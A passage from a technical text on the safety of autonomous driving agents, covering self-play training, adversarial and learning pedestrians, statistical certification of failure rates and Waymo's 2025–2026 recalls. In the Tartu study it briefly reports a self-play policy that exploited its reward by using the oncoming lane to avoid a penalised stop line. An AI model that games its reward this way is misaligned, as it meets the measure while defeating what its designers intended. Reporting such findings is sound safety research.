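The theorem also assumes that every agent runs the controller. This matters because two agents share the work of stopping. The margin that Guo and colleagues add between them is

$$\delta = d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other, $a$ is how hard each can brake, and $d_0$ is a fixed extra distance. The factor $2a$ counts both agents' brakes.

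Two cars approach each other on a single-lane road at 10 m/s each, and each can brake at 5 m/s². Their closing speed is 20 m/s, so with $d_0 = 2$ meters, the margin is 400/20 + 2 = 22 meters. If both shields start braking at that distance, each car travels 10 meters and they stop 2 meters apart.

Now suppose car B has different software and keeps its speed. Car A brakes at 22 meters, as designed. The cars collide 1.3 seconds later, with A down to 3.4 meters per second and B still at 10, a closing speed of 48 kilometers an hour. If B brakes as hard as A but one second late, they still collide at a closing speed of 42 kilometers an hour.

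A larger margin would not save car A if B never brakes, because B would hit it after it had stopped. Car A would need somewhere to pull over, and would have to make sure there was such a place before entering the single-lane stretch. This is again the worst-case analysis, with a control bound that allows B to keep its speed.

Contracts have the same weakness, because car A may already be on the bridge when car B breaks its promise to wait. These methods are useful for a fleet whose owner can verify that every member runs the same software. A car in that fleet still needs a separate filter for everyone else, one that relies on their braking only as far as the control bound allows.

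Agents with correct software can also receive wrong inputs. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed the observations of a few agents in simulated teams. The teams' safety costs rose substantially while their task reward stayed close to normal, so an operator who monitored only reward could miss the problem. The undisturbed agents can compensate, but not reliably. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents that trust one another to respect shared limits become more predictable, and so easier to mislead.

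The assumed adversary had full knowledge of the team's policies and the state of the environment, so ordinary sensor faults would probably do less harm. The result is still a reason to doubt safety figures from tests in which every agent receives accurate observations.

### Practicing among copies

A simulator is the obvious place to explore, but it needs other road users who react to the agent. Self-play provides them by training the agent among copies of itself, which improve as it does.

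The largest published example is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometers, the run cost less than $8,000. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and one network controlled them all.

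Each road user received its own random weights for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, obeying signals and driving smoothly, because identical drivers would have made poor practice. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. An agent could see only its own weights, so it had to cope with drivers whose priorities it didn't know.

The finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. It also beat the best specialized systems on three public driving benchmarks without training on any human driving. On one of them, which replays situations from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged it could have avoided five of them. The rest mostly involved benchmark cars that swerved into it, or scenarios that began with two road users already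 overlapping.

Those scenarios add up to about 100 hours of driving. Five avoidable collisions in 100 hours is far worse than one incident in 17.5 years. Some of the gap is due to errors in the recorded data and to the scenarios themselves, which include difficult merges and turns. But the 17.5-year figure also comes from driving among agents controlled by the same network.

### Why a copy is not like a person

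A chess program can learn to beat anyone by practicing against copies of itself, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving also requires coordination. Keeping left works as well as keeping right, provided everyone does it, and a reward for arriving safely doesn't specify which. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that copies can settle on a convention that works perfectly among themselves but is alien to people. A person who meets such a car doesn't know its convention. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behavior one of the main challenges in putting self-play policies on real roads.

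Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu, observed this directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a policy much as Apple did, on a map of their city, then set up 63 encounters between two copies of it, one driving on a main road and the other on a side road where it had to give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 percent of the encounters. Hiding the line that marks who must give way changed the outcome in only one encounter. The two copies always agreed on who should go, but not by following the traffic rules. If a person had been driving on the main road and expecting priority, the car on the side road might have pulled out in front of them.

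The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39 percent of scenarios. When someone was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15 percent of scenarios and usually passed behind them instead of stopping. At some red lights, it used the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, because the simulator penalized only crossing the line. These behaviors are partly a failure of reward design, since the reward included nothing for yielding at stop lines and nothing specific for yielding to pedestrians. Sisask and colleagues also used networks a tenth the size of Apple's, and their policies scored much worse on the shared benchmarks.

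Cornelisse and colleagues tested how self-play drivers fare with people by placing them in 10,000 recorded scenes where everyone else repeated their recorded actions. A policy trained purely by self-play caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes. The rate was 0.7 percent for a second policy, which was penalized during training for departing from a simple model that imitated human drivers and was built from only 30 minutes of recordings.

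Collisions were also less severe with human data. With pure self-play, 23.3 percent of collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. In the version with human data that the researchers examined for severity, the figure was 2.0 percent, or about one collision. Much of the difference arose because the pure self-play policy drove faster. It took roughly the same routes as people but finished in an average of 38 time steps, compared with 64 for the policy with human data.

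This is good evidence that a little human data helps, although recorded people can't react to the car. On the 200 hardest scenes, the policies trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well any of these results carry over to real roads.

More training among copies of itself doesn't make an agent as safe around other actors as it is around the copies. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-play driver at intervals over 100 billion training steps. The driver almost never caused a collision with copies of itself. Among cars that followed standard rules for keeping their distance, its collision rate was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. It did worst among recorded human drivers.

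Distelzweig and colleagues consider Apple's random driving styles a compelling but resource-intensive remedy. The Tartu policy also trained with random styles but still relied too heavily on others to cooperate, so variety may not be enough, at least in a small network.

The Tartu experiment also shows that a careful driver can do little about a careless one. The tenth of cars that gave the least weight to avoiding collisions were involved in 49 percent of them, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include such a car. The weight the other car gave to avoiding collisions made little difference.

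### Pedestrians that learn, and opponents that attack

In many simulators, pedestrians follow a script. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own way of moving and its own rewards. Pedestrians lost points for straying into the road but could still jaywalk, and a car's penalty for a collision doubled if it hit a pedestrian. On a set of 80 difficult driving scenarios, the car trained this way scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 54.2 for one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On a broader set of 335 scenarios, the gain shrank to 3.5 points.

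Reactive pedestrians and cyclists therefore seem to help most where encounters with them are hardest. They still don't behave quite like people. On a standard measure of realism, SHRED scored 0.721 and a model that imitates recorded traffic scored 0.752. Chang and colleagues warn that the measure is based on agreement with recordings, which doesn't prove that behavior is sensible. They did not test the car on real roads.

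Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, looked more closely at what the pedestrians learn. They trained one car with 12 pedestrians, each with a hidden tendency to jaywalk. A network decided when each pedestrian should go or wait, and a script handled the route. The pedestrians lost points in a collision and gained a little for waiting when the car approached fast. The researchers then tested each car with both kinds of pedestrian, for 500 episodes per combination:

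| Car trained with | Tested with scripted pedestrians | Tested with learning pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | 65% reached the goal, 20% collided | 65% reached the goal, 16% collided |
| Learning pedestrians | 76% reached the goal, 16% collided | 78% reached the goal, 14% collided |

The main result is a drop in collisions from 20 to 14 percent, but the pedestrians account for some of it. In the top row, the car is the same in both tests, and it collides less often with the learning pedestrians because they wait for it. The scripted pedestrians never wait, so the first column is a better test of the car. In that column, training with learning pedestrians reduced collisions from 20 to 16 percent. That difference is small, and luck could explain much of it, but the car's improvement in reaching its goal is more convincing.

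A car that learns to expect pedestrians to wait for it could be dangerous around people who expect it to stop. In a study by Aryan and colleagues, the car averaged 8.1 meters per second when within 3 meters of a jaywalker and 5.4 when that close to someone on a crosswalk. Jaywalking accounted for 13 percent of crossings but 62 percent of collisions, which makes a jaywalking crossing about 11 times as risky as an ordinary one. Yet when they removed jaywalking entirely, the collision rate fell only from 16 to 15 percent, so hidden intentions can't be the car's main problem. They call the 14 percent a relative improvement and say that a real car would also need explicit safety layers.

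Adversarial training goes further and rewards the other road users for making the car fail. This kind of training produced the simulated pedestrian who learned to hide whether she was on a Segway. It can find traps that no designer thought of, though that experiment also showed signs of overfitting to the training opponent. Researchers are now applying the approach to whole driving policies. *CounterPlay* (2026) cites several attempts from the same year, including ADV-0, which treats training as a contest between a driver and an adversary.

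The designer has to limit what such an adversary may do. Without limits, it can ram the car, which teaches the car nothing except perhaps not to drive. The limits amount to a control bound, and a car that has practiced only against attacks within them may be unprepared for anything else.

### From the simulator to the road

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving skills learned through self-play in simulation transferred to real-world observations after light adaptation of the perception system. This adaptation addresses the difference between simulated and real images, but not how human drivers differ from the copies of itself that the car trained with.

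PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, uses a self-play policy to propose several paths and a separate safety layer to check them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. This separation is sensible because the policy can learn behavior in simulation that doesn't suit human traffic.

Companies' purchasing or negotiating programs may face a similar problem if they learn from dealing with one another. None of these experiments tested software agents that learn among other companies' agents, so the collision and safety rates are weak evidence about them. The training methods also don't transfer easily, because they rely on one designer setting the whole team's rewards, and rival companies have no reason to share their policies or accept a common cost budget. The companies could sign contracts like those between the shields, but each would need a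 way to verify that the other's program complies, including after updates.

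## Testing the agent before and after release

A car's training record is a poor guide to whether it is safe enough to release, because the car has adapted to the actors it trained with, so the team needs a separate test. Before running it, they have to choose an acceptable failure rate and work out how many trials it takes to show that the car's rate is lower.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the finished car makes $N$ independent test turns and fails in $k$ of them. If its true failure rate were $\varepsilon$, the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer would be the left side of this inequality:

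$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

When the inequality holds, the team can say with confidence $1-\beta$ that the true rate is below $\varepsilon$, because a car with a rate of $\varepsilon$ or more would do this well with probability at most $\beta$.

With no failures, the sum is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 turns. As a rule of thumb, the number of turns needed is 3 divided by the rate. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 turns, and two raise it to about 6,300.

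The rule also applies to miles. US roads have roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. Regulators require far less before release. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase. A clean record over that distance shows only that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. That is enough to catch a car that makes frequent mistakes, but far too little to estimate its death rate.

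A test with this little data also rejects some good cars. A car that fails once in 10,000 turns is ten times better than the 1-in-1,000 standard, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 turns. Repeated testing makes the opposite mistake, accepting a bad car, more likely. If a team tests 20 versions that all fail once in 1,000 turns, at least one has a 64 percent chance of passing without a failure. To limit this risk, the team can decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and divide $\beta$ among them.

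The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange when the same people come back every day. Suppose the car makes 3,000 turns in front of the same 30 commuters. If a failure depends mainly on the commuter's temperament, the team has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and 30 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 10 percent.

### Certifying only the situations the car understands

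Hu applied the bound to the belief-space filter, which guards against fewer actions as the car learns what type of person it is facing. In 20,000 ten-second simulations against a deceptive opponent, the car failed 438 times (2.19 percent), either by hitting the opponent or by leaving the road. With 99.999 percent confidence, the bound certifies that the car is safe in at least 97.34 percent of such encounters.

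Most of the failures followed an inference error, meaning that the person acted outside the control bound the filter had inferred. This happened in 475 trials, 338 of which ended in failure. The car failed in 100 of the other 19,525 trials.

Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated situations to predict, from the start of an encounter, whether the inference would be correct. He then repeated the test only on situations the classifier accepted. The car failed in 107 of 20,000 trials, which certifies 99.21 percent safety. Of the 107 failures, 101 involved an inference mistake that the classifier had not predicted.

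In exchange, the car has to refuse some situations, 4.67 percent of them in a separate check of the classifier. These are much more dangerous than the rest. If all the tests drew their situations in the same way, the car would have failed in more than a third of the ones it refused. Hu suggests handing control to the human driver or switching to a more cautious filter certified for that situation. A robotaxi has no driver, so it would need the second filter, whose performance is not included in the 99.21 percent. Hu found that demanding a larger safety margin at the start of every encounter instead refuses far more situations for the same certified safety.

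The certificate covers only the simulated opponent used in the test. Hu argues that a less aggressive opponent should cause no more failures, which fits the 2023 experiments with this kind of filter. But in those experiments, the filter failed over six times as often when a hostile person was free to break its assumptions as when the person kept to them. A certificate obtained with one opponent can therefore be badly wrong about another.

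Even the better figure allows a failure rate of 0.79 percent, or about eight failures a day for a car that has a thousand such encounters daily. Few pedestrians are trained to deceive, so the rate on a street should be much lower, but the certificate doesn't establish how much lower.

### Choosing the test actors

Recorded traffic is inexpensive and contains situations no designer would think to invent. However, recorded road users cannot react to the test car, which can make it look more or less safe than it is. If the test car brakes for a pedestrian, a recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have stopped. Recordings also cannot show people learning to take advantage of a test car that always yields. They are most useful for checking what the car detects and predicts, and for replaying old failures after every software change.

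Simulated actors can react, but only in ways their designers programmed or they learned in training. Traffic that brakes for the learner, as in Isele and colleagues' experiment, can make the learner look safer than it is. A team can reduce this problem by testing with actors that react in different ways, including some that yield late or not at all, and reporting the results for each type separately. It should also keep the test actors out of training, since drivers trained by self-play look much safer among copies of themselves than among unfamiliar cars.

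Adversarial actors can find failures in an hour that random traffic might not reveal in years. The failure rate they produce doesn't predict the rate on a street, because nobody knows how often people there behave that way. A low rate may also mean that the adversary is weak, not that the agent is safe. To check, the team can train several adversaries separately and for longer. If the longer-trained ones keep causing more failures, the team hasn't found the worst behavior yet.

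Human volunteers react realistically, but there are never enough of them to certify a car. Even a perfect record over the 540 crossings in the game of chicken at walking pace would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 180. Experiments like this are better used to check whether simulated actors react realistically, since the large number of trials needed has to be run in simulation.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

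Self-driving cars also cover many miles on public roads. NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, reports that Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023. Even if nobody had died, 61.5 million miles would show only that deaths occur less than once in about 20 million miles. Comparisons with human drivers therefore tend to use more common outcomes, such as serious injuries.

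Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The certainty of that figure depends on how many crashes it is based on. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same miles and the robotaxis had 5, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 88 to 98 percent because of chance alone. If those counts were 20 and 1, the measured reduction would still be 95 percent, but the range would widen to between about 72 and nearly 100 percent.

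The crash rate for human drivers is harder to estimate than the rate for robotaxis. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but people often don't report minor ones, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Robotaxis also drive mostly in cities, where there are more crashes per mile than on freeways, so they shouldn't be compared with the national average for human drivers. An independent researcher can count the reported robotaxi crashes, but needs the company's mileage, broken down by type of road and ideally by time of day, to check the rate.

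A reduction close to 95 percent would be very good evidence that the cars prevent serious injuries where they drive. It is still compatible with the failures of November 2026, because most of those incidents involved no crash.

### Three kinds of recall in one November

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can finish the update before it files the recall.

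| Problem | Recall filed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | December 10, 2025 | 3,067 |
| Driving onto flooded roads | May 1, 2026 | 3,791 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2, 2026 | 3,871 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 |
| Responding to manual traffic control | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 |

The first three counts come from official recall documents. Rivers and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, give 4,488 for the November recalls. The Machine Record, a register of such incidents, cites a report that gave 3,871, but that number is from the July recall.

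The school bus problem began with a software release that reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

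Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November after the update. Waymo had believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In all, the district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal puts the number of vehicles at 2,895.

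NHTSA's reason was that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. However, the fix came only about nine weeks after the faulty release, and the query came almost a year after the fix. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 percent would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would suggest that the fix helped without solving the problem. Outsiders can't tell how large the majority was, because the total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer, when few school buses are on the road.

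Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones also returned after a fix. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began to resume it on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between October 1 and November 9.

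California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11 and announced the ban on November 17 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The department cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and an encounter on Highway 280, where a video showed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to November 5, while the recall documents list three incidents on November 9. The recall also counts eight incidents up to November 6, so both can be right. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). When it filed the closed-lane recall on November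 19, it was still working on a fix.

The other recall that day followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on November 6.

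### Mispredicting people and misreading rules

The three November problems were not mainly failures to predict where someone would move. Cars in closed lanes had missed or overridden signs and cones. The car at the intersection had to interpret an officer's signal and keep following it once the officer was out of view. Flooded roads, the subject of NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), involve no other actor.

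The school bus failures came from both inaccurate predictions and the priority the software gave them. The rule is to stay stopped, whatever the bus driver seems to want, but the software let a prediction about other vehicles override it. Better predictions would have prevented some of these violations, but giving the rule priority, as Waymo says its fix did, should have prevented all of them.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that a remote assistance error let a car pass a stopped school bus in Austin. The NTSB investigation covers this and similar incidents. Tests of the driving software alone would miss such an error, so testing should also cover the remote staff and the instructions they can give.

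A collision filter doesn't help much with any of this. A car passing a stopped school bus on an empty street may be far from hitting anyone, so its margin $V$ would be well above zero. The designer has to either add the violation to the failure set or include in the control bound a child who runs out from in front of the bus. The second option is more general, but it requires the car to recognize that a stopped bus makes such a child likely.

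The clearest test of the control bound came in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The company said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The car may have had no way to avoid the collision once the child appeared. It is harder to judge whether the car should already have been going slowly enough to avoid it, given the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the other children nearby.

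The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials send companies a temporary zone that their cars must leave or stay out of. This is more reliable than having the cars interpret traffic cones, as long as officials send the message.

### What a fleet's record shows after an update

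A fleet's total mileage combines many software releases, but strictly speaking the evidence for each release starts from zero. At two million miles a week, a new release must run for about ten days without a failure to show that its failure rate is below one per million miles. Showing a rate below one per 100 million miles would take nearly three years, and the company will have replaced the release long before then.

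Engineers can reasonably reuse some evidence from earlier releases, such as evidence about the brakes. But the school bus case shows that it is risky to assume an update affects only the part it changes. The cars already had features for getting out of the way, and these had caused no known problem of this kind until the predictions they relied on changed.

Crash statistics did not reveal that problem. The faulty release was in wide use for about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles, before the fix began to reach cars, and it caused no collisions. Waymo found the cause because its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often. Violations, sudden stops and interventions by a safety filter are much more common than crashes, so they reveal a change sooner. They are useful only if they track the harm the team cares about, and an update may change that relationship.

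Even common violations can take a while to measure if the situation is rare. Suppose the fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, or 400 times a week. Showing that the cars illegally pass the bus less than once in 1,000 encounters would take seven and a half weeks of school without a violation. A change this specific would not show up in the crash rate for all driving.

A fleet's average crash rate can also change without any change to the software. After Waymo paused freeway driving, for example, all of its miles were on other roads, where crashes are more frequent per mile, so a higher overall rate in December would not mean that the cars were driving worse.

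Releasing an update gradually limits the harm it can do but also slows the collection of evidence. If 1 percent of the fleet gets the new version, it drives about 20,000 miles in the first week. If no failures occur over that distance, the company can conclude only that the failure rate is below one in 6,700 miles. The company can then expand the release in steps, each large enough to test for a rarer kind of failure.

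Running the old and new versions on the same streets at the same time also controls for weather, traffic and construction. But people can't tell which version a car is running, so they react to both according to the habits they formed around the old one. The comparison therefore leaves out the policy-induced shift, which appears only once most of the cars run the new version. Updating one whole city at a time lets people adapt to the new version, but the company then has 15 cities to compare instead of 4,488 cars.
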